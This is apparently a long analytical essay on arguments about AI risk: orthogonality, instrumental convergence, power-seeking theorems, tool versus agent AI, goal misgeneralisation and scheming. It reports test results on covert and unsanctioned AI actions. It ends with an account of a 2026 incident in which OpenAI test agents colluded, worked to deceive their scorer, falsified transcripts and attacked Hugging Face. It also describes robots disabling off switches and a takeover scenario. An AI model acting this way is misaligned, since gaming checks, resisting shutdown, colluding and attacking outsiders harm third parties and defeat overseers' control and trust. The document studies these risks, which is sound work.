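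Whether competition would eliminate a paperclip maximiser depends on how much its goal slows its growth. Suppose two self-copying machines each start at one kilogram, and the paperclip maximiser doubles its mass at a rate 1 per cent slower. The faster machine reaches the mass of the Moon after about 76 doublings, when the slower one is about 60 per cent as large. With a 10 per cent handicap, the slower machine would be about a two-hundredth as large. A tiny handicap therefore doesn't eliminate the paperclip maximiser while there is still room to grow, though it might in a long struggle over the same material. The objection includes no estimate of the handicap.

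It is also doubtful that valuing intelligence for its own sake avoids the difficulty. "Intelligence" is much vaguer than "paperclip", and people have argued for over a century about how to measure it. A system whose goal was more intelligence would have to keep deciding what counted as intelligence as its understanding went through the same changes.

The author's evidence from human history supports both sides. Evolution shaped people to eat, mate and seek status, but they have also built particle accelerators, and some have ruined their lives over chess. The author takes this to show that goals broaden as intelligence grows. But people's goals have spread in many directions, as monasteries and birth control show, rather than narrowing to the pursuit of intelligence. That fits Taylor's view better than Land's. The author also admits that people still like sugar even when they know why evolution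 gave them the taste.

One commenter thought that competition might not favour intelligence, because ants are very successful without much of it. If small programs could replicate easily and copy useful tricks from one another, vast numbers of simple programs might defeat a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people to control the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a fair answer about ants, but programs that mutated quickly enough might keep up.

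The author regards the possibility of an early winner as the strongest objection. A system with a thin goal doesn't need to compete with rivals forever if it can defeat them all once and prevent new ones from appearing. The author answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats that it could not fully model. Its goals might also drift, because a real neural network is a messy physical system. The author mocks the scenario as "Godlike means, buglike ends" and finds it hard to believe that a system reflective enough to conquer everything would be too oblivious to notice that its goal was an accident.

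This answer shows that the winner would need to stay intelligent, but not that it would stop wanting paperclips. It could notice that its goal was an accident of training and not be bothered, just as people go on loving their children after learning why evolution made them do so. Once it had won, it would have no rivals left to punish it for wanting paperclips. Its goal could still drift by accident, though a system that cared about its goal would have a reason to check for drift.

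The post lists results that would count against its argument:

- More capable models keep exactly the goals that their training gave them, even through major changes in their concepts.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals and don't drift towards widening their own options.
- Agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.
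- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- One system locks in a thin goal before selection has had time to work.

The author deserves credit for stating these conditions in advance, but they are loose. A commenter who agreed with the argument still had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. Researchers could run contests between agents today, but the outcome would depend heavily on what the chosen environment rewarded. The result about locking in a goal would come too late to be of much use, because the system would already have won. The author admits that the argument would be much less comforting in that case, even if it were right about the long run.

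Despite its title, the post doesn't refute strong orthogonality as Yudkowsky defines it, because his claim is about how hard an agent is to design, not which agents win. The post also doesn't show that wanting paperclips requires the kind of defect that he says would refute him. It does support a more modest conclusion, that competition would tend to remove systems whose goals prevented them from gaining knowledge and resources. Competition has much less effect on goals that knowledge and resources would help achieve, such as making paperclips.

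### Convergence, control and safety

Armstrong (2012), in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, points out that doubting the thesis, which people often find reassuring, should also worry them. If every superintelligence ends up with the same moral code whatever its creators do, they can't choose its goals. They couldn't keep it making paperclips, but they also couldn't keep it working for a company or a country.

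A commenter replied that this is true almost by definition, just as nobody can make a reliable calculator that gives 3 as the sum of 1 and 1. Others said that people who expect moral convergence already accept the conclusion and welcome it. Armstrong didn't claim much for the argument, which he called "kinda neat", but he answered that he knew several philosophers who believed in convergence and had not thought this through.

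Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, pointed out how strange full convergence would be, since engineers would have to be unable to build a machine that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them by any standard except one. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested a less mysterious way convergence could happen. The only practical routes to superintelligence, such as artificial evolution or copying clever people, might happen to allow only a few goals. Machines with other goals would still be possible, but nobody would know how to make them.

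Only the moral realist's objection, if it were right, could make AI safe for people without anyone having to steer it, and even then safety would depend on what morality requires. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* accepts that a superintelligence might discover that killing everyone is objectively good, and concludes that people ought not to resist in that case. A machine could also do terrible damage before it discovered the moral truth, and a commenter on Armstrong's post raised the possibility that it would destroy the Earth first. Another noted that a paperclip maximiser that foresaw moral enlightenment could stop improving itself just short of it, if it knew where to stop. Railton's weaker claim would lower the risk without removing it, because a machine without moral sensitivity would be unlikely but still possible.

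Obliqueness would make AI harder to steer, because even if developers gave a system exactly the goal they wanted, that goal might not survive the system's learning. Taylor thinks that nobody can carry existing human values into a superintelligence intact, and that people would do better to think about modest increases in intelligence.

How cost affects safety depends on what developers train a system to do. If specialised systems are much cheaper, the world may get many limited machines rather than a single dominant one, which would remove some dangers. But a system whose goal is tied to its skills is also hard to correct, because its developers can't change only the goal. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* thought that a system trained to chat would be easy to make friendly, while one trained to win long games would more naturally seek power. If so, safety gets harder to achieve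 as developers train more systems to carry out long plans.

Of the four objections, the one from selection would be the worst for people if it were right. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* allows that a superintelligence might not care whether people survive, and its author explains in the comments that the post doesn't argue that peaceful coexistence is likely. If competition removes every goal that takes effort and adds nothing to a system's power, it would remove concern for human beings as well as the goal of making paperclips.

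## Whether a capable system must want anything

A paperclip maximiser would be dangerous because it would pursue its goal regardless of what people think of that goal. A machine with no goals of its own might be just as intelligent without posing this danger, and several prominent scientists expect AI to be like that.

### Intelligence without ambition

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker blames the fear of a robot uprising on a confusion between intelligence and motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to use new means to reach a goal, and points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He argues that humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process. A designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that ingeniously barbecue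 themselves for people to eat. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he remarked that few people who predict an AI takeover consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wishing to dominate anyone.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make much the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Animals evolved a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve, so LeCun and Zador think their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that intelligence and dominance don't always go together even in animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. LeCun has also told the *Financial Times*, as Business Insider reports, that intelligence isn't linked to a desire to dominate even in humans.

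Pinker and LeCun share Bostrom's premise that intelligence doesn't determine motives. Bostrom uses it to warn that a superintelligence may not be benevolent, while they use it to argue that a superintelligence needn't want to dominate. Both conclusions are reasonable and compatible with each other.

A machine that doesn't value power for its own sake might still seize it as a means to something else. Pinker's definition of intelligence makes this more plausible, because taking control could be one of the new means a clever machine finds to reach its goal.

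### Two senses of "want"

Wanting something can mean feeling a desire for it, or it can mean acting in ways that keep bringing it about despite obstacles. A man who longs for years to write a novel but never writes a page wants it only in the first sense. A thermostat presumably feels nothing, but if someone opens a window in January, it keeps the heating on until the room is warm again.

Wanting in the behavioural sense comes in degrees. The more kinds of obstacle a system can get past to reach an outcome, the more strongly it wants that outcome. A wind-up car that hits a chair leg keeps pushing against it. A robot vacuum cleaner goes round the chair but can't get past a closed door. A burglar who finds the door locked tries the windows, and may come back the next night with a crowbar.

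The argument that capable AI could be dangerous depends only on the behavioural sense of wanting. A person about to switch a machine off is an obstacle to nearly anything the machine might be doing. A machine that is good at getting past obstacles may get past that one too, whether or not it feels anything.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in a public debate with LeCun and Zador about their article. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches the person off first. The best solution includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct. Zador objected that people would retaliate against a real robot, so attacking them would rarely be its best plan. Both can be right, because the best plan depends on how likely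 each outcome is.

### A chess robot and its off switch

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have such tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he illustrated this with a chess-playing robot whose score depends only on how many games it wins. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument about self-protection to the claim that a machine that should play good chess, and can't play when it is off, should try to stay on.

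Suppose the robot wins five games a day and has 100 days left to play, but there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off now. If it does nothing, it can expect 250 wins. Disabling the switch would take one day, with a 10 per cent chance that the owner catches the robot at the start and switches it off for good. If it tries this, it can expect 0.9 × 99 × 5, or about 446 wins, so disabling the switch is the better plan.

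In general, let T be the number of days left, p the chance of a shutdown if the robot does nothing, c the number of days that disabling the switch takes, and q the chance that the attempt fails. Disabling the switch is better when

(1 − q) × (T − c) > (1 − p) × T

The number of games the robot wins each day cancels from both sides of the inequality. The same inequality therefore applies to a machine that treats patients or calculates digits of pi at a steady rate. This is why otherwise unrelated goals can lead to the same instrumental goal.

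The inequality also shows when a machine would leave its switch alone. With the other numbers unchanged, the attempt stops being worthwhile once its chance of failure reaches about 49 per cent. If the chance of a shutdown is only 1 per cent, the robot gains nothing even from an attempt that is sure to succeed, because the day it loses equals the expected loss it avoids.

Omohundro applies the same reasoning to computing power and money. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot might break into computers or rob banks. It would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. But a machine might accept a change to its goals if the alternative were worse. For example, a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones if the victors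 would otherwise destroy it.

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that many agents would share: preserving themselves, keeping their final goals, improving their thinking, improving their technology and acquiring more resources. He thinks keeping its final goals may matter more to a software agent than surviving, because another copy with the same goals can carry on the work.

None of these instrumental goals is universal. Bostrom points out that an agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that an agent facing equally powerful rivals may find extra resources not worth the effort of acquiring. The sea squirt larva swims until it settles on a rock, then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

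LeCun argued in the debate that the coffee robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt this, using a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine may still be unsure whether it counted correctly or whether each paperclip meets the specification. It could go on checking indefinitely, and acquire more resources to do so, as long as the extra checks took away nothing it valued. A possible remedy is to attach a small penalty to every check, so that the machine stops when another check is no longer worth the penalty.

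LeCun's more general reply was that developers would put safeguards into the machine's objective, just as manufacturers put brakes in cars. In the chess example, disabling the switch gains the robot about 196 wins, so a penalty of 200 wins for touching it would stop the robot. But the penalty would not stop the robot from copying itself to another computer. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro warned that a capable system would treat such barriers as problems to solve. For instance, a system with a built-in revulsion against modifying itself might build another machine to do what it couldn't.

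In his 2008 talk, Omohundro was describing what AI systems would do once they became powerful enough, but Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) takes him to be writing about the kind of AI that already exists. If he were, ordinary chess programs would refute him, because they choose only among legal moves and their calculations never include unplugging the computer. His argument applies only to a system that can predict what its owner will do and act outside the game.

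Pinker thinks stories about machines that pursue a goal too literally are self-refuting. They require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that is clever enough to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request, although Pinker considers understanding what a speaker means to be part of intelligence.

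However, a chess robot may disable its off switch even though it knows its owner would object, because only wins count towards its score. Pinker distinguishes thinking from wanting, and knowing what the owner wants is a kind of thinking. His point about testing is stronger, because engineers who noticed a robot guarding its switch could change its scoring rule before giving it real power. That remedy depends on the robot behaving the same way during tests as afterwards.

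### What the theorems prove

The chess calculation covers one choice by one robot. To get a more general result, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. These mathematical models specify a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less.

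Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve many different goals. For an agent in state s, their formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over a range of reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

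Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

The main result is that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Roughly, such a symmetry exists when one path offers a copy of every option another path offers, plus others. These symmetries are common where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it, because it would then have no further choices.

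Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a simple example from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Assigning the scores 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes gives six possible goals. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so staying alive is best under two-thirds of the goals, although none of them awards points for survival itself. If a living Pac-Man could reach 99 different outcomes, staying alive would be best under 99 per cent of such goals.

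The proof in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" involves no feelings or evolved instincts, so it is a reply to the objection that worries about power-seeking AI come only from imagining machines as people. It is weaker evidence about what a trained model will do, because the theorem is about policies that are exactly optimal in environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to learned policies for later work.

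Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from one set of outcomes, someone can rearrange them so that it chooses from a larger set. They proved that if there are always n ways to do this, and they all produce different settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. A program that always chooses the same action is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

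An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also meets the definition. It survives two times out of three because two of the outcomes involve surviving. So an agent can have what the paper calls a tendency to seek power without pursuing anything or wanting power in either sense. The chess robot is different because it would change its plan to overcome a new obstacle.

The theorems also give equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal, including odd ones. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and they could deliberately pick one of the minority that make accepting a shutdown the best option. The theorems therefore don't refute LeCun's point about brakes, but they do suggest that developers would have to add the brakes on purpose.

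A model's reward during training may not become its goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a network's behaviour but don't guarantee that it will try to get more reward in new situations. So even if most reward functions favour power, most trained models may not seek it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because customers want systems they can direct towards many different tasks.

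### Tools and agents

One way to avoid the problem would be to build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool calculates which action would do best by some measure and explains the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected future AGI to work mainly as a tool. He thought such a tool would have no reason to trick its user, because its instructions don't include bringing the outcome about.

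Gwern replies that people want results more than advice. A traveller who asks for directions would usually prefer to arrive without having to drive. A person who approves every step also slows the process down. If an analysis takes nine minutes and a manager takes one minute to approve it, a faster computer can make the whole process at most ten times as fast, because the minute for approval remains. Any further gain requires hurrying or removing the manager.

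Human checks may also become less useful as the AI improves. In chess contests where each team combined people and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the people on the other team made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

Drexler thought many specialised services could do the work of a general agent. That might reduce demand for such an agent, but it would not remove the pressure to let each service act without waiting for approval.

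Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a baker wants to find the lowest of 1,000 oven settings that burns a cake. She needs about ten cakes if she tests the middle setting and keeps halving the range, but she may need hundreds if she tests settings at random. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, but reached superhuman strength by playing against itself and trying positions people had never played.

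This part of the essay uses "action" very broadly, to include a network giving more attention to one part of an image than to another and a program choosing its next training example. These choices can improve a system's predictions without making it pursue anything in the outside world. For example, a chemistry model may pick the most informative experiments while a person decides what to do with the results.

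Another reply to Gwern is that most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of data, and developers can then add a small component that acts. Language models give some support to both sides, because developers train them first on text and then by reinforcement learning, and sell them as agents.

Learning from text also weakens LeCun and Zador's argument about evolution. Language models didn't evolve, but they learn from the writing of people, who did evolve and often care about survival and status. Gwern observes that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text. A system can play a part without having a stable goal, but doing so can still have real effects if its outputs control a computer.

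A tool might also advise its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for the owner would make good use of everything she has, and the AI may be her most useful resource. The tool could recommend this without wanting more freedom in either sense, just as a route finder can recommend a motorway without wanting to drive on it. The owner would still have to agree, but Gwern's economic argument gives her a reason to.

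In 2018 Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI, partly because it would be "commercially dubious". The demand for agents shows why this was a poor guide to what people would build. Customers can want something done, and prefer a system that doesn't give up when it runs into difficulty, without wanting a machine with desires.

### Persistence on long tasks

Longer tasks require a system either to make very few mistakes or to recover from the ones it makes. Suppose a task has 200 steps and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. A system that gives up at the first mistake will finish about 13 per cent of the time. If it recovers from nine mistakes out of ten, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. On METR's tests, the best models can complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023, so they have probably become more persistent in the behavioural sense.

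The time horizon alone can't show how much more persistent a system is, because greater reliability would have the same effect. A system that never recovered from a mistake, but made one on only one step in 1,000, would also finish that task about 82 per cent of the time. Researchers could distinguish persistence from reliability by putting the same obstacle, such as a missing file, in short and long tasks and recording whether the model looks for another way to finish.

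*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AI systems will become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites an OpenAI model, o1, that left its test environment to repair a broken test, and another that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. These cases show that a language model can get around obstacles its developers didn't plan for, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more on longer tasks.

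The kind of obstacle matters at least as much as the length of the task. An employer would be pleased if an agent worked around a missing file, but not if it worked around an instruction to stop. Researchers could test for the second behavior by telling a model to stop at different points in a task and checking whether it is less likely to obey when it has nearly finished. If developers reward a model only for finishing, its training gives it no reason to treat the instruction differently from the missing file.

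## Why capable systems may be hard to steer

A model that works around an instruction to stop is no longer doing what its developers want. Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable system could have almost any goal, including one that leads it to do far worse. A disaster is therefore possible under the thesis, but it could still be very unlikely. Anyone who thinks developers will probably fail to steer such a system has to explain how it would get the wrong goal when the developers are trying to give it the right one.

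### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes three claims that people who worry about AI often run together:

1. A highly intelligent system with goals that are bad for people is possible.
2. There is a substantial chance that people will build one.
3. Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a highly intelligent system is nearly certain to be bad for people.

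The first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is easy to defend. The second depends on how developers make AI. The third treats a future system as a random draw from all possible minds, very few of which have goals that suit humans.

Developers design AI systems deliberately rather than drawing minds at random. Nearly every possible string of a thousand letters is gibberish, but nearly every page in a library makes sense because people wrote it on purpose. The post makes a similar point about software engineers, who overwhelmingly don't want to destroy the world. Their efforts might be enough to produce safe AI even if it is much harder to make than dangerous AI.

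The post also reports its author's polls of readers on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In another, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. These samples are tiny, and the post concedes that some readers may have taken "no relationship" to mean no logical connection.

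One commenter replied that the thesis is only a small part of the case for worrying about AI. Bostrom and Russell, for example, also argue from instrumental convergence or from the way a measure fails when a system tries to maximise it. Another commenter thought the thesis was useful mainly against the common guess that a clever enough AI would be kind by default. A third said they had believed, until reading the post, that the thesis was the main reason for concern. The post is right that the thesis can't show that bad goals are likely. But as the first commenter said, careful writers don't rely on it alone, so whether their worry is justified depends on their other arguments.

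### Three ways to get the wrong goal

A developer can write down a goal that leaves out something important. Suppose a clinic's scheduling system has the goal of making the average wait as short as possible, and ten patients arrive together. Nine of them need five minutes each, and the tenth, who has chest pains, needs an hour. The average wait is 22.5 minutes if the nine short appointments go first and 72 minutes if the patient with chest pains does. So the system puts that patient last. This is correct by the goal it was given, because the developer forgot to include urgency, and a more capable system would do the same.

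Even developers who know exactly what they want can reward only what they can measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. For example, there might be a thousand possible ways to repair a program. Nearly all raise its test score by making it work better, but one gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A system that considers ten repairs at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding that one. If it considers all thousand, it will always find that repair, and will choose it if only the score counts. Greater capability therefore makes a flawed measure more dangerous to rely on.

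Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) gives an example that also shows how gaming a measure can be fairly harmless. A language model proposes plans for a hospital, a second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considers enough plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick something absurd, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. They don't expect blackmail or an attack on the hospital's computers, because nothing in the records of past lawsuits would make such plans look especially safe. That seems right for this measure. But the chess robot's score did go up when it protected itself from its owner, so whether gaming a measure leads to useless behaviour or to a bid for control depends on the measure.

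The third way is harder to notice because the reward can be correct. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than to look for the coin. Both goals earn full reward as long as the coin stays there, so no one could tell from the training score which one the system had learned.

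The researchers fixed this simply by putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training games, which taught the system to go after the coin. This is encouraging, though it helped that they knew which two goals to separate. An assistant could similarly learn either to give correct answers or to give answers that its raters believe. Its developers can separate those goals only by using questions that they know the raters get wrong, and such questions will be harder to find as the assistant becomes more capable than the developers.

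Belrose and Pope doubt that there is always an answer to what a system "really" aims at. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. If every small black dot in its surroundings is a fly, the frog eats equally well whether it is after flies or dots, so natural selection can't favor one aim over the other. They conclude that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that developers likewise only need AI that behaves well in the situations it will meet. That standard is easier to meet for a frog whose pond stays much the same than for a highly capable system, which would meet situations its training never included. One of them might be its first real opportunity to escape control.

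### The counting argument

If several goals fit the training equally well, one might try to estimate the danger by counting them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used an argument of this kind in a report on scheming, which in this literature means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A system that isn't scheming gets a high reward only if its goal is close to what the training rewards.
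2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it has a reason to behave well for as long as its developers can still change it.
3. Many more goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour.
4. Without further information, developers should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They take the case of a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A rule that fits all the examples could give any answer to the other problems, and only one such rule always adds correctly. If training picked one of these rules at random, the network would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts, whereas real networks do learn to add.

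Networks can represent the bad rules, as Belrose and Pope show by citing work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. In one case the bad networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples. The bad networks often had parameters similar to the good one's, but ordinary training did not find them.

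Belrose and Pope argue that the underlying mistake is to assume that all the possibilities are equally likely. A die can come to rest at any angle, but it almost never balances on a corner. The same assumption would give any event a 50 per cent chance, because it either happens or it doesn't.

They are right that little follows from a count alone. Suppose that for every goal the developers would accept, a thousand unacceptable ones fit the training. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the chance of an acceptable goal is about 0.1 per cent. But if each unacceptable goal is only a ten-thousandth as likely as the acceptable one, the chance is about 91 per cent. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) limits its general statement of the argument to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer result. The main question is therefore which goals training favours,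 and a count can't settle that.

The comparison with arithmetic also has a weakness. Researchers can detect a network that has merely memorised its examples by giving it new ones, but a schemer would pass this test because it gives the right answers for as long as it thinks doing so serves its plans. One commenter therefore argued that a system clever enough to scheme could perform well in training with nearly any goal. So the success of ordinary machine learning is good evidence that networks learn general patterns, but much weaker evidence about why a system that understands its own training behaves well.

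Another commenter thought that simple goals should get more weight than complicated ones, which is more sensible than weighting them all equally. This doesn't guarantee safety either, since the simplest goal that fits a system's training may not be the one its developers want. For example, if a game's coin is always at the right end of the level during training, "go right" fits the training as well as "find the coin" does, and it is simpler.

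Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of AI systems spontaneously becoming schemers is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low figure, because it leaves open whether scheming will occur. They also offer some reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. For instance, they say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. That reason is much weaker now that recent models can write out their reasoning at great length before they act.

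The pessimists' case also has a problem with evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no testable theory of why AI systems would end up with alien goals. The criticism is fair to the extent that pessimists can explain away any good behaviour by an AI as scheming. But researchers can test predictions from the three mechanisms in current systems, and several teams have done so.

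### Misbehaviour in controlled tests

A fault in one small part of a model's training can affect its behaviour much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user about them. The trained model then sometimes gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of these questions, it did so about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

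The researchers also trained a copy of the model on examples in which the user had asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. That copy showed no such change, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the first model had learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, and acted that way on other subjects too. If so, it had learned a goal, or at least a character, that went far beyond what anyone meant to teach it.

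The researchers chose data that was bad in a particular way, so the experiment doesn't show that normal training has this effect. OpenAI researchers later found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. They could do this because the misbehaviour was easy to see. A more capable system might generalise just as broadly from a fault in its training but show the resulting misbehaviour less openly.

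In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that a user would want. They trained two OpenAI models to consider written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini.

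A thirtyfold reduction is strong evidence that training can change this behaviour. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed this. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but acts covertly in 2 per cent of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the rate in situations it takes to be real. More capable models will probably recognise tests better, so a low rate will become less reassuring unless researchers can make their tests more realistic.

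The UK government's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs during cyber testing. That is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 14 per cent if the runs were independent. The systems ran with their safeguards switched off, so the figure reflects what they tended to do when little prevented it, not how often customers would see such behaviour. The same tendency would matter more in more capable systems, since each unsanctioned action could achieve more.

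### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger failure occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

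OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents ended up sharing an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

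Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness, so they organised large projects to find out how the system worked and how to deceive it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong. OpenAI hadn't set up the transcript check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

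This is a clear case of gaming a measure. The developers hadn't forgotten to say which weakness to use, because the instructions specified it, but the agents tried to pass by whatever means seemed likely to work. It is also a case of instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks all sought wider access to computers, and none of their tasks required attacking another company.

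The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as an attempt to raise their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing but would give the others useful information. Others pressured agents to do the same if they had little time left. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate in other settings might be responsible. METR couldn't investigate this because the agreed scope excluded causes in training. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

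METR also found that some agents had tampered with the record of what they were doing. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scoring system, never people. But METR was relying on the same transcripts and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful tampering.

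How far the findings apply to other systems depends partly on which models took part. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber requests turned off. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused, according to its reasoning quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report.

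In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view of the incident. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were trying to steal answers, but found them cooperating on a large scale. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. In her scenario, those copies could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit later, more capable models, until they controlled the development of new systems. By then, governments might also depend on such systems.

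A commenter offered the milder interpretation that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped. This fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that they wanted power for themselves. It is still worrying, because a more capable system that tried equally hard to complete a task could do far more damage. Another commenter asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on isolated computers. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but it wouldn't have made the agents less willing to attack.

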